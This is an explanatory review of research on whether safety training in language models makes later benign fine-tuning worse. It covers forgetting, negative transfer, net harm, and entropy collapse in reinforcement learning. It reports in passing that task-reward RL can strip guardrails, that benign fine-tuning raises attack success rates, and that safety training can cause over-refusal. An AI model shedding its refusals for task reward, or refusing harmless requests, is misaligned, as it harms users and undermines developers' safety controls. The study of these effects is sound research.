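# When earlier safety training makes later benign fine-tuning worse

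## What would count as earlier safety training making later training worse?

Developers train a large language model in stages, each starting from the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) produced by the previous one. Safety training is any stage meant to make the model's behaviour safer, most often by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Much of the training that follows has nothing to do with safety. For example, the developer may train the model on mathematics or code, or a company may adapt the finished model to its own customer-service records. Such later training counts as benign fine-tuning when the data contain nothing harmful and the people running it have no harmful purpose.

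Researchers have known since 2023 that benign fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals. It is less clear whether earlier safety training can make the results of that fine-tuning worse. A model with less safety training might have learned the later task better, or might even have ended up safer. Testing this requires comparing models with different amounts of safety training, but many experiments measure a single model before and after fine-tuning.

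### The usual stages, and where safety training sits

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and a further 50 or 100 billion tokens adapted the models to long documents. Mid-training still uses next-token prediction. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically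 with less data than the phase before it and more than the phase after.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For Olmo 3 it had three steps:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given example answers.
- Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The Olmo team used a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).
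- In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers, and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward, such as a mathematical result that a program can verify.

A model that has learned in this way to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests is called aligned. The order of the training stages varies between developers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, has eight stages: SFT, then RL for reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three stages of tool use, and finally RL from human feedback to improve open-ended answers that no program can check.

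Safety training often shares a stage with other training. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, safety prompts made up about 4% of the SFT prompts and 6% of the DPO prompts, while the RL data covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to RL, recommends establishing safety during preference optimisation, because RL on a task reward will otherwise remove a guardrail to raise task completion by a few points. Most safety training still happens after pretraining, according to *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), but that paper moves it to mid-training, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests a version that begins in pretraining. Whichever stage includes safety training, other training usually follows, even before the developer releases the model.

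Last, the customer fine-tunes the model, either by downloading the weights or by uploading a dataset to the developer's fine-tuning service. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, a very common method that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights fixed and learns a low-rank correction to them. Low-rank means that the correction can be written as the product of two thin matrices, which takes far fewer numbers.

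Two measurements recur in this literature. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, so lower is safer. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. A low ASR means little without a check on over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero. When Zhao and colleagues mid-trained a model on unsafe prompts alone, ASR fell to zero, but over-refusal rose sharply and the model became less useful.

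### Forgetting, negative transfer and net harm

A is safety training, B is benign fine-tuning, and A→B is A followed by B. S is a safety score, here 100 minus the ASR in per cent, and T is the score on the task that B teaches. All models start from the same base model. Terms like "damage" or "interference" refer to three different quantities.

**Forgetting** is the safety that the model loses during B:

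forgetting = S(A) − S(A→B)

The formula comes from research on continual learning, the study of networks that learn tasks one after another. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) subtract the network's current score on an old task from its best earlier score on that task. With only two stages, the best earlier score is the score after A. Forgetting is negative when the score improves. For example, the average safety score of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model rose from 67.7 after DPO to 70.7 after RL, although safety was not among the four domains of the RL data.

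**Negative transfer** is the loss on the new task:

negative transfer = T(B) − T(A→B)

*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) credits Rosenstein and colleagues with first finding negative transfer in experiments. In *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) formally defined it as occurring when a learning algorithm's expected error on the target task is higher with the earlier data than without them. They insist on using the same algorithm in both cases. If a model that had the earlier data is instead compared with the best result any method could reach on the target data alone, the gap may come from the method. The amount of target data also matters. A model without earlier training does badly when target data are scarce, so almost any earlier training helps, but even slightly mismatched earlier training can hurt if there are plenty of target data.

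Chaudhry and colleagues call a network's inability to learn a new task intransigence, and measure it against a reference model trained on all the tasks' data together. *Knowing when we do not know* (2021) instead uses a reference model trained on the new task alone, which gives the same form as the formula above. Methods that reduce forgetting tend to increase intransigence, because keeping the network close to its old state preserves its performance on the old task but makes the new one harder to learn.

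**Net harm to safety** compares two models after both have gone through B:

net harm = S(B) − S(A→B)

A positive value means the model would have ended safer without A. A second version compares different amounts of safety training. If a is a smaller amount than A, the net harm of the full amount is S(a→B) − S(A→B).

An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose the same base model is trained in five different ways, with the following scores out of 100.

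| Training after pretraining | Safety score S | Task score T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 30 |
| A | 95 | 26 |
| B | 40 | 70 |
| A→B | 55 | 70 |
| Half of A, then B | 62 | 70 |

Safety training raised the safety score by 60 points, from 35 to 95, and benign fine-tuning then lowered it by 40, so the model forgot two thirds of that gain. It still ends at 55, while the model that never had safety training ends at 40, so net harm is 40 − 55 = −15, a benefit of 15 points. Negative transfer is zero because both models reach 70 on the task. The last row shows that half the safety training would have left the model at 62, so the second half did net harm of 7 points even though safety training as a whole helped. A researcher who saw only the fall from 95 to 55 could not infer any of this.

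A line of algebra connects the two safety measures:

net harm = forgetting − [S(A) − S(B)]

The bracket is the aligned model's lead, before its own benign fine-tuning, over the model that had B alone. Forgetting becomes net harm only when it exceeds that lead, so that the aligned model ends up behind the other one. In the example, the lead is 55 points and the forgetting is 40, so the aligned model is still 15 points ahead. The fragility of safety training, however severe, is therefore not evidence that the training backfired.

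### The alignment tax is a different cost

The phrase "alignment tax" often turns up in the same discussions, and it refers to an earlier moment. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes a general concern that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, calls the tax an additional cost for aligning a model and warns that developers may not adopt techniques with a high one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, turn this into a formula. With G for a score on a suite of general tests:

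alignment tax = G(before A) − G(after A)

The safety tax is the loss of ability that safety training (A) causes immediately, before any later fine-tuning (B). *SAVeR²* (2026) defines a "safety tax" on reasoning in the same way, relative to the same model before safety alignment. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which measures the tax across languages, also uses an unaligned counterpart as its baseline, since a model may do badly in a language because it was already weak there. Sun and colleagues trace part of the tax to gradient conflict, where two training objectives would change the weights in opposing directions.

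In the invented example, the tax on the task is 4 points, from 30 down to 26, and B removes it completely. It is just as possible for safety training to leave every test score intact but reduce the network's plasticity, its ability to learn new data under a fixed training budget. The tax would then be zero, and negative transfer would appear only later.

The distinction is harder to draw when safety training comes early. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that average benchmark performance fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, which it describes as a minimal safety tax. But the models were tested after DPO, so the figure combines any immediate loss with any further loss or recovery from the later stages. Pretraining was also too expensive to repeat, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to chance.

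### The 2023 finding and its missing comparison

Much of the current interest goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two aligned models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer for harm from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate, a stricter version of ASR, is the share of answers that scored 5.

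Training on Alpaca raised the rate from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on Dolly raised it somewhat less, to 12.1% and 23.9%. The team followed the official fine-tuning recipe for Llama-2, and higher learning rates and smaller batches generally raised the rate further. Mixing 250 to 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate down to around 20%, still far above the original 5.5%. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists later studies that found the same pattern with other models and data, including one in which training Llama-2 on grade-school mathematics compromised its safety.

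The experiment clearly showed forgetting, the only one of the three outcomes it could test. It could not show net harm because both starting models had already been safety-trained. Testing for net harm would require the harmfulness rate of an unaligned Llama-2 after the same pass over Alpaca. A rate above 16.1% would mean that safety training still reduced harmfulness after fine-tuning, while a lower rate would mean that it left the model more harmful than if it had never been safety-trained. Testing for negative transfer would require the same unaligned model and a measure of how well each model learned the new material.

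Qi and colleagues suggested two causes, catastrophic forgetting of the initial alignment and a tension between being helpful and being harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations proposed since, including that alignment mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, that it depends on a sparse set of parameters, and that the large amount of pretraining data pulls a fine-tuned model back towards its earlier behaviour. These explanations address why safety falls during B, but none by itself implies that the model becomes less safe than one that had no safety training.

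### The controls a study needs

To measure negative transfer or net harm, researchers must put every starting model through the same B, with the same questions, answers, number of steps, learning rate and choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The answers are easy to overlook, but when Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly and let the model being trained write the answers, harmful behaviour rose much less than with the original human-written answers.

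The following results from Zhao and colleagues cannot establish net harm or its absence, because the sign of the result depends on who wrote the data for B. They fine-tuned several versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on general data without any safety examples. A plain base model trained on reasoning that it wrote itself ended with an ASR of 11.6%. Another copy of the base model, trained on reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6, ended at 20.4%. Two versions with earlier safety data from other research projects ended at 15.9% and 18.0% after training on reasoning written by a different model, one with safety mid-training. The earlier safety data seem to have done net harm of 4 to 6 points compared with the first base model, but to have helped compared with the second.

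The comparison model should also go through an equally long non-safety stage in place of A. Otherwise, the aligned model differs from it both in having seen safety data and in having had more training. Comparing a released base model with its released chat version is common but weaker still, because the chat version has also learned to follow instructions, which alone could change how it learns B. Experiments that vary the amount of safety data should replace any removed safety examples with ordinary data, so that the total amount of training stays the same.

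Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, come close to the full design. They made six copies of a partly pretrained 1-billion-parameter model and trained each on 500 million more tokens of one kind of text: safety text, one of two sorts of web text, discussion of norms, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. All the copies then went through identical SFT and DPO, with three random seeds. During DPO, one web-text copy lost 32.2 percentage points of refusal, averaged over three tests, while the safety-text copy lost 24.0. These figures measure forgetting. They also support the claim that there was no net harm, but only because the safety-text copy began DPO refusing no more than the web-text copy. If their starting points had been unequal, it would have been necessary to compare final refusal rates instead. The shared SFT data included refusals, so the experiment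 tests the effect of additional safety text and does not test models with no safety training at all. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were.

OpenAI researchers ran a similarly strict comparison on a larger system. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) changes only the method of safety training and holds the architecture, the rest of the training data and the amount of safety training constant. It can therefore compare two kinds of A, but not different amounts of it.

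Researchers also need repeated runs. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes over Dolly, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. A five-point gap in either direction between single runs of a safety-trained model and its control would fit within that spread.

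## Does a safety-trained model learn later tasks less well?

Negative transfer, T(B) − T(A→B), is the new task's score without earlier safety training minus its score with it. Few studies report both scores. In those that do, which cover supervised fine-tuning of small models, the two scores are within about two and a half points of each other or favour the safety-trained model. The effect on later reinforcement learning is harder to judge. Earlier training can plausibly make it less effective, but the experiments that show this varied the amount or kind of ordinary fine-tuning, not the safety data.

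### Training in both orders

In an early study, *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024), Ung, Sun and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on a capability task and a safety task, one after the other, in both orders. The three capability tasks were ARC (grade-school science questions), CommonsenseQA (common-sense questions with five options) and CommonsenseQA 2.0 (yes-or-no common-sense questions). The first of the three safety tasks, ToxiGenQA, was to judge whether a statement about a demographic group is toxic. The second, BBQ, was to answer questions that invite a stereotype, where the right answer is often that the text doesn't give enough information. The third, SaFeRDialogues, was to reply gracefully to someone who objects to an offensive remark. The team cut each dataset to 2,261 examples, trained for 100 steps per stage and averaged the results over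 three random seeds.

Their subject was forgetting, and they did not list the score for a capability task learned alone. It follows from two numbers that they did list. When the capability task came first, they gave its score after both stages and the points it had lost during the safety stage, and the sum is the score before the safety stage began. For ARC followed by ToxiGenQA:

T(B) = 77.11 + 0.10 = 77.21

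The ARC score is also 77.21 in the other two ARC pairs, as expected, because the model had not yet been trained on any safety task. A model that learned ToxiGenQA first and ARC second scored 75.15, so negative transfer for this pair is 77.21 − 75.15 = 2.06 points. The table shows the same calculation for all nine pairs, along with the forgetting in each order.

| Capability task | Safety task | Capability score, learned alone | Capability score, safety first | Negative transfer | Safety forgotten when it came first | Capability forgotten when it came first |
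|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | ToxiGenQA | 77.21 | 75.15 | 2.06 | 6.87 | 0.10 |
| ARC | BBQ | 77.21 | 77.64 | −0.43 | 43.45 | 1.02 |
| ARC | SaFeRDialogues | 77.21 | 75.95 | 1.26 | 3.21 | 0.38 |
| CommonsenseQA | ToxiGenQA | 70.27 | 72.81 | −2.54 | 3.98 | −0.05 |
| CommonsenseQA | BBQ | 70.27 | 71.32 | −1.05 | 46.85 | 16.87 |
| CommonsenseQA | SaFeRDialogues | 70.27 | 70.02 | 0.25 | 0.84 | −0.03 |
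| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ToxiGenQA | 61.08 | 60.60 | 0.48 | 38.05 | 9.29 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | BBQ | 61.08 | 59.43 | 1.65 | 13.52 | 7.37 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | SaFeRDialogues | 61.08 | 60.17 | 0.91 | 4.36 | −1.00 |
| Average | | | | 0.29 | 17.90 | 3.77 |

Models that had safety training first scored an average of 0.3 points lower on the later task, though they scored higher in three of the nine pairs. The CommonsenseQA test has 1,221 questions, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of questions alone. None of the nine differences is clearly larger than chance would produce. Scores on the safety tasks were an average of 0.06 points lower when a capability task came first, so neither kind of training interfered with learning the other.

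Even 0.3 is probably too high. The team carried the best first-stage model into the second stage, so the recovered score for a task learned alone may come from the best run, while the score after safety training is an ordinary average. For ToxiGenQA, the recovered first-stage score is 91.16, but the score in a separate list of results at the same learning rate is 89.87.

Other features of the design could hide real interference with later learning. Most of the tasks share a question-and-answer format, so a model that had learned ToxiGenQA or BBQ had already practised answering in the required form, and that practice may have offset some interference. SaFeRDialogues does not share the format, and its three differences are all positive. Their average of 0.8 points fits this explanation but is too small to confirm it. A better control would have been a model first trained for equally long on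 harmless questions. The safety tasks also did not teach refusal. Ung and colleagues chose the base model over the chat version because refusals might have complicated the results.

On average, models forgot safety tasks much more than capability tasks. Accuracy on BBQ fell from 98% to between 51% and 55% after training on ARC or CommonsenseQA. Accuracy on ToxiGenQA fell from 91% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after training on CommonsenseQA 2.0. Among the capability tasks, CommonsenseQA still lost 17 points after training on BBQ. Losses also varied across demographic groups, and in the worst case one group in ToxiGenQA lost 10 points more than the average. Ung and colleagues link the greater forgetting of safety to the sharper minima they measured after two of the three safety tasks. A third training stage with as little as 5% of the original safety data nearly restored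 the safety scores, but slightly lowered accuracy on the capability task.

A model can therefore learn a new task almost exactly as well as one that had no safety training, while losing most of what safety training had taught it. The results do not show whether there was net harm, because the team did not report safety scores for a model trained only on the capability task.

Newer work has repeated the safety-first half of this design with real refusal training. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) safety-trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, then fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics, sentiment classification or code. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate even when the data were harmless. Because the second stage always started from the safety-trained model, the results measure forgetting but not negative transfer. The most effective method,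 dark experience replay, stores safety examples with the aligned model's original outputs and penalises the model during fine-tuning for departing from those outputs. It lowered the attack success rate while maintaining performance on the new task. This bears indirectly on negative transfer, because if a model could learn mathematics or code only by giving up its refusals, preserving them should have reduced its performance on the new task.

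### When only the safety data change

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They taught the Llama 2 7B base model to follow instructions with 52,000 examples from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues. They trained one copy on these examples alone. For the others, they added up to 7,700 harmful prompts, each paired with the answer given by Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's safety-trained model. For the smaller safety sets, they chose the prompts most similar to the later task, the prompts least similar to it, or a random selection.

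This refusal training lowered the harmfulness score from 63.3% without safety data to about 21–22% with 1,000 examples and 3.3% with the full set. The team then fine-tuned every copy on the same benign data and measured how well each model performed. The datasets were SAMSum, which has about 16,000 messenger conversations with summaries, and Alpaca, the collection of ordinary instructions that Qi and colleagues had used in 2023.

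| Safety examples during instruction tuning | Score after SAMSum | Score after Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 5.75 |
| 1,000 (three selections) | 45.5% to 51.2% | 5.99 to 6.31 |
| 5,000 (three selections) | 50.1% to 51.2% | 6.04 to 6.89 |
| Full set | 51.0% | 5.96 |

Every safety-trained copy did better on both tasks than the copy without safety data, by 5 to 11 points on SAMSum.

It is hard to attribute a benefit of that size to the safety data. One thousand refusals are about 2% of the instruction-tuning data, and it is unclear why they would help a model summarise chats. Using the full set of refusals did not help more, since the best SAMSum score came from one of the 1,000-example selections. More likely, the copy without safety data was a poor starting model for some unrelated reason. It scored 39.8% on SAMSum in a second run, in which the team added safety examples to the fine-tuning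 data. The weakness therefore does not seem to come from one unlucky round of fine-tuning, though it could come from an unlucky round of instruction tuning.

On Alpaca, the safety-trained copies differ from one another by more than the 0.2 points separating the copy trained on the full set from the copy trained on none of it. The order also reversed when the team mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data, with the full-set copy scoring 5.66 and the copy without it scoring 5.95. On a cautious reading, Hsiung and colleagues found no sign that refusal data make later supervised fine-tuning less effective, but they did not show that such data reliably help.

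The comparison is limited in two ways. The team trained on safety and instruction data in the same stage, which is common practice, so the comparison doesn't test a separate safety stage. The safety-trained copies were also trained on slightly more data in total, because the team added safety examples without removing any others.

### Starting from a base model or an instruction-tuned one

There is much more evidence from a looser comparison, between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Developers commonly release the two together, and anyone planning further training has to choose between them. The instruction-tuned version has usually had extra training in mathematics and code as well as safety training, so the other training could cause a difference in how well the two models learn later tasks, or hide one.

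A team at Shanghai AI Laboratory compared base and instruction-tuned starting points for *Intern-S1* (2025), a scientific model built on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. Using a small model, they fine-tuned each version both directly and after further pretraining. The instruction-tuned version had an advantage only on the coding benchmark, and the two finished about level elsewhere. The team guessed that the earlier post-training had added real coding skill, but in other subjects had mostly activated abilities that the base model already had and that fine-tuning could activate just as well. They judged the instruction-tuned version an acceptable starting point.

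Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, ran a larger comparison on five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both models in each pair to write better code, first by supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers and then with one of two preference methods. On tests of whether the code works, base models improved by 28.8% on average and instruction-tuned models by 4.9%. Base models improved in 67% of the comparisons and instruction-tuned models in 51%. Sivapiran and Uddin describe this as higher plasticity in the base models.

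The percentages are relative to each model's starting score, so they are a poor guide to negative transfer, which depends on the final score. On a test of code efficiency, the Llama 3 8B base model improved by 82%, but only from 6.5% to 11.8%, while the instruction-tuned version finished at 57.3%. The table shows the share of short programming problems from two standard sets that each model solved at the first attempt, before and after training with DPO, one of the two preference methods.

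| Model family | HumanEval, base start | HumanEval, instruction-tuned start | MBPP, base start | MBPP, instruction-tuned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 72.0 → 73.8 | 85.4 → 85.4 | 75.9 → 73.3 | 79.9 → 81.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.2 → 53.0 | 61.0 → 56.1 | 63.0 → 69.0 | 64.6 → 63.0 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 3.0 → 1.8 | 39.0 → 37.2 | 55.6 → 60.8 | 54.8 → 53.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 33.5 → 34.1 | 66.5 → 66.5 | 57.9 → 57.9 | 62.2 → 63.0 |
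| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 46.3 → 43.9 | 72.0 → 73.2 | 71.2 → 72.5 | 75.7 → 74.9 |

The instruction-tuned model scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons, sometimes by a very wide margin. The exceptions are Llama 3 and CodeLlama on MBPP, where fine-tuning from the base model gave scores 6 and 7 points higher. These two cases fit the definition of negative transfer. However, MBPP+ has 378 problems, so a score near 65% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and differences of 6 or 7 points are suggestive but not conclusive.

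Neither case singles out safety training as the cause. Llama 3's instruction-tuned version fell from 64.6% to 60.1% on MBPP during the supervised stage, before preference training began. Sivapiran and Uddin built the training answers from the models' own output and seem to have used the same dataset for the base and instruction-tuned models in each pair. If the base model generated that dataset, the instruction-tuned model was trained on answers from a model that was worse at programming.

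The Shanghai team also considered more than final scores. They worried that an instruction-tuned model gives a narrower range of answers, which could matter little for supervised fine-tuning but a lot for RL.

### Why a narrowed model gives reinforcement learning little to work with

Supervised fine-tuning supplies the right answer even when the model could not have produced it, whereas RL can only strengthen answers the model has sampled. Three quantities help describe whether the model explores enough.

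**Entropy** measures how spread out the model's choice of next token is. If the model gives token v a probability p_v, then

H = −Σ p_v log p_v

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when a model gives all the probability to one next token, and 0.69 nats when the model splits the probability evenly between two. A split of 94% to 6% gives 0.23 nats, and 97.5% to 2.5% gives 0.12.

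**Pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is simply the average success rate. Researchers usually draw a larger number of samples, n, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A problem that the model solves once in 20 attempts adds only 0.05 to the pass@1 total but 0.5 to the pass@10 total. Pass@10 therefore gives much more credit for solutions that the model finds only occasionally.

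**Group-relative advantages** are the training signal in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL method for mathematics and code. The model writes a group of g answers to the same prompt and a program gives each a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, write the advantage of answer i as

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

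where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers in a group are correct, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all are wrong. Such a group teaches the model nothing.

How often this happens depends on p, the model's chance of success on the prompt. Assuming independent samples, Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, give the probability of a uniform group as

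P(uniform) = pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ

If each group has 8 samples and the model succeeds 98% of the time, about 85% of groups (0.98⁸) are all correct and provide no training signal. At a 2% success rate, the same share of groups are all wrong and also provide no signal. At 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are all correct or all wrong.

Aphale and Liu also calculate the average strength of the signal, before any division by the standard deviation. If a fraction r̄ of a group is correct, the variance of its rewards is r̄(1 − r̄). The average of r̄ over many groups is p and the average of r̄² is p² + p(1 − p)/g. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

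average variance = p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

For groups of 8, this is 0.219 when p is 50% and 0.017 when p is 98% or 2%, about one-thirteenth as large. Dividing by the standard deviation, as in the formula from Liu and colleagues, enlarges the advantages in groups with mixed rewards but leaves them at zero in groups where every reward is the same.

Little is lost when every sample in a group is correct, because the model already solves the problem. The damage comes from problems the model always gets wrong, and a narrowed model can have many of these without it showing in the average score. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first solves every problem half the time, while the second gives the same answer on every attempt and so always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With 8 samples per problem, more than 99% of the first model's groups are mixed, so it can improve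 on every problem. The second model's groups are all uniform, so it learns nothing from RL. The difference would show up in pass@8, which is 99.6% for the first model and 50% for the second.

Refusal training could in principle narrow a model in this way, because refusals tend to resemble one another. But RL on mathematics uses mathematical prompts, and a model that always refuses in the same words may still try many approaches to a math problem. Safety data are also often only a small share of the training mix, as in Olmo 3.

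### Does more fine-tuning spoil later reinforcement learning?

Aphale and Liu tested the narrowing idea by varying only the length of supervised fine-tuning. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B on 5,000 programming problems with worked reasoning, and saved it at five points between 1.0 and 5.8 passes over the data. They then trained each saved model on new problems for the same 400 steps of GRPO, using groups of 8 and rewarding code only when it passed all its tests. They repeated both stages with three random seeds and evaluated the models on 40 problems.

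| Passes over the SFT data | Entropy before RL (nats) | Pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL (20 samples) | Pass@10 after RL (128 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

Longer fine-tuning raised pass@1 before RL but lowered the best pass@10 during RL, from 80.6% to 48.1%. Developers normally pick the model with the highest pass@1, which here would have been the worst one for RL. The most heavily trained model's pass@1 fell to 2% by step 200, when about 85% of its groups would have been uniform.

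In the more thorough test, with 128 samples per problem, the gap between the shortest and longest fine-tuning is 4 points instead of 32, and the best result comes from 1.9 passes. The two tests' scores for the model with the least fine-tuning differ by about 20 points, far more than the difference in sample counts would explain, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

It also did not appear in a second model. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B started with a pass@1 of 35% to 41%, and all four versions finished RL with a pass@10 between 84% and 88%. Aphale and Liu expected this from their formula. With groups of 8, most groups become uniform only when the success rate drops below 8.3%, and DeepSeek-Coder started at more than four times that level.

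The formula explains why a collapsed model stays collapsed better than it explains why the model collapsed. At the Qwen model's starting pass@1 of 18.7%, the formula predicts that only 19% of groups would be uniform. The true share was probably higher from the start, because the formula treats all problems as equally hard. When some problems are easy and others almost impossible, more groups are uniform than the average success rate implies.

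Low entropy is not the whole cause either. Aphale and Liu raised the entropy of the most heavily trained model with label smoothing, which spreads some probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. Pass@1 before RL rose to 60%, but the best pass@10 during RL was 21%, the lowest in the study. Random variety does not replace the variety among plausible solutions that a model needs.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, December 2025) found no such harm from long fine-tuning. The researchers invented biographies of fictional people and taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model two separate skills, recalling facts from its weights and reading new facts from the prompt. They then used RL to teach it questions that need both, starting from four points in the supervised stage. RL worked poorly after 1,000 supervised steps, when the training loss was still 0.44. It worked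 far better after 2,000 steps and best after about 3,000, when the loss was 0.05. Another 1,000 steps reduced the loss to 0.0004, close to memorising the data, and entropy from 0.13 to 0.07 nats, but the results after RL neither improved nor got worse.

The two studies may have reached different results because of their tasks. Aphale and Liu used programming problems for both stages, so a model that had settled on one way of writing programs still wrote them that way when RL began. Cheng and colleagues changed the task between stages. Their model had memorised what it was taught almost perfectly but answered only about a quarter to a third of the combined questions, which left many groups with both right and wrong answers.

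When Cheng and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model directly on the combined questions, a high score before RL was a poor guide to what it could still learn, as with the Qwen programming model. In one comparison, the directly tuned model began RL with 72% on familiar types of question, against 27% for the model taught the separate skills. After RL, on questions involving relations absent from training, the directly tuned model averaged 32% over three runs and the model taught the separate skills averaged 49%.

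Liu and colleagues provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. They fine-tuned three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on the same mathematics and logic problems, using four kinds of solution, and then gave them all the same reinforcement learning (RL) with GRPO. Models whose reasoning varied more after fine-tuning tended to be more accurate after RL, with an average rank correlation of 0.77, whereas accuracy before RL did not predict accuracy after it. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the most varied solutions to the logic problems improved from 67.5% to 78.3%. The same model trained on the bare answers, with no reasoning, started higher at 69.6% but finished lower at 75.6%. However, each correlation rests on only four kinds of data per model, and on the mathematics problems the most varied solutions beat the original ones by less than 0.1 points in two of the three models.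 The bare answers also fit the theory poorly, because they produced almost no variety in reasoning yet ranked second of the four on logic for that Qwen model.

All three studies varied ordinary fine-tuning data. None compared models trained with and without refusal examples before the same RL, as Hsiung and colleagues did for supervised fine-tuning. The nearest measurement is the entropy check in *Intern-S1*. On a set of mathematics prompts, a fine-tuned base model had an entropy of 0.19 nats, and an instruction-tuned model that had gone through further pretraining and fine-tuning had 0.15. That difference reflects everything that differed between the two models, including the further pretraining. In the Shanghai team's experience, adjusting the RL settings can often compensate for a difference of that size. Evidence that safety training weakens reasoning when it comes last does not supply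 the missing comparison, because it measures the safety tax.

A direct test would compare two copies of a base model that get the same instruction tuning, except that harmless examples replace the refusals in one copy's data, and then the same RL on mathematics. Besides the final scores, it should record each copy's pass@k and share of uniform groups on the mathematics prompts before RL starts. If refusals narrow only the model's answers to harmful requests, both measurements should match across the two copies.

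## Could safety training cost a network its ability to learn?

A model might learn a later task badly because its earlier training clashes with that task in particular, or because it has become worse at learning anything new. Researchers call the second problem "loss of plasticity."

Plasticity loss and forgetting can each happen without the other. A network may learn a new task slowly while still doing every old task perfectly, or it may learn the new task easily but lose its ability to do the old ones.

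Language models lose plasticity, but only after very long training. For a model with a billion parameters, the best estimate is that the decline begins after training thousands of times longer than a typical safety stage. Ordinary safety training (as opposed to safeguards built to impede learning) is therefore unlikely to cause a general loss of plasticity, although no one seems to have measured this directly.

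### Early experiments on image networks

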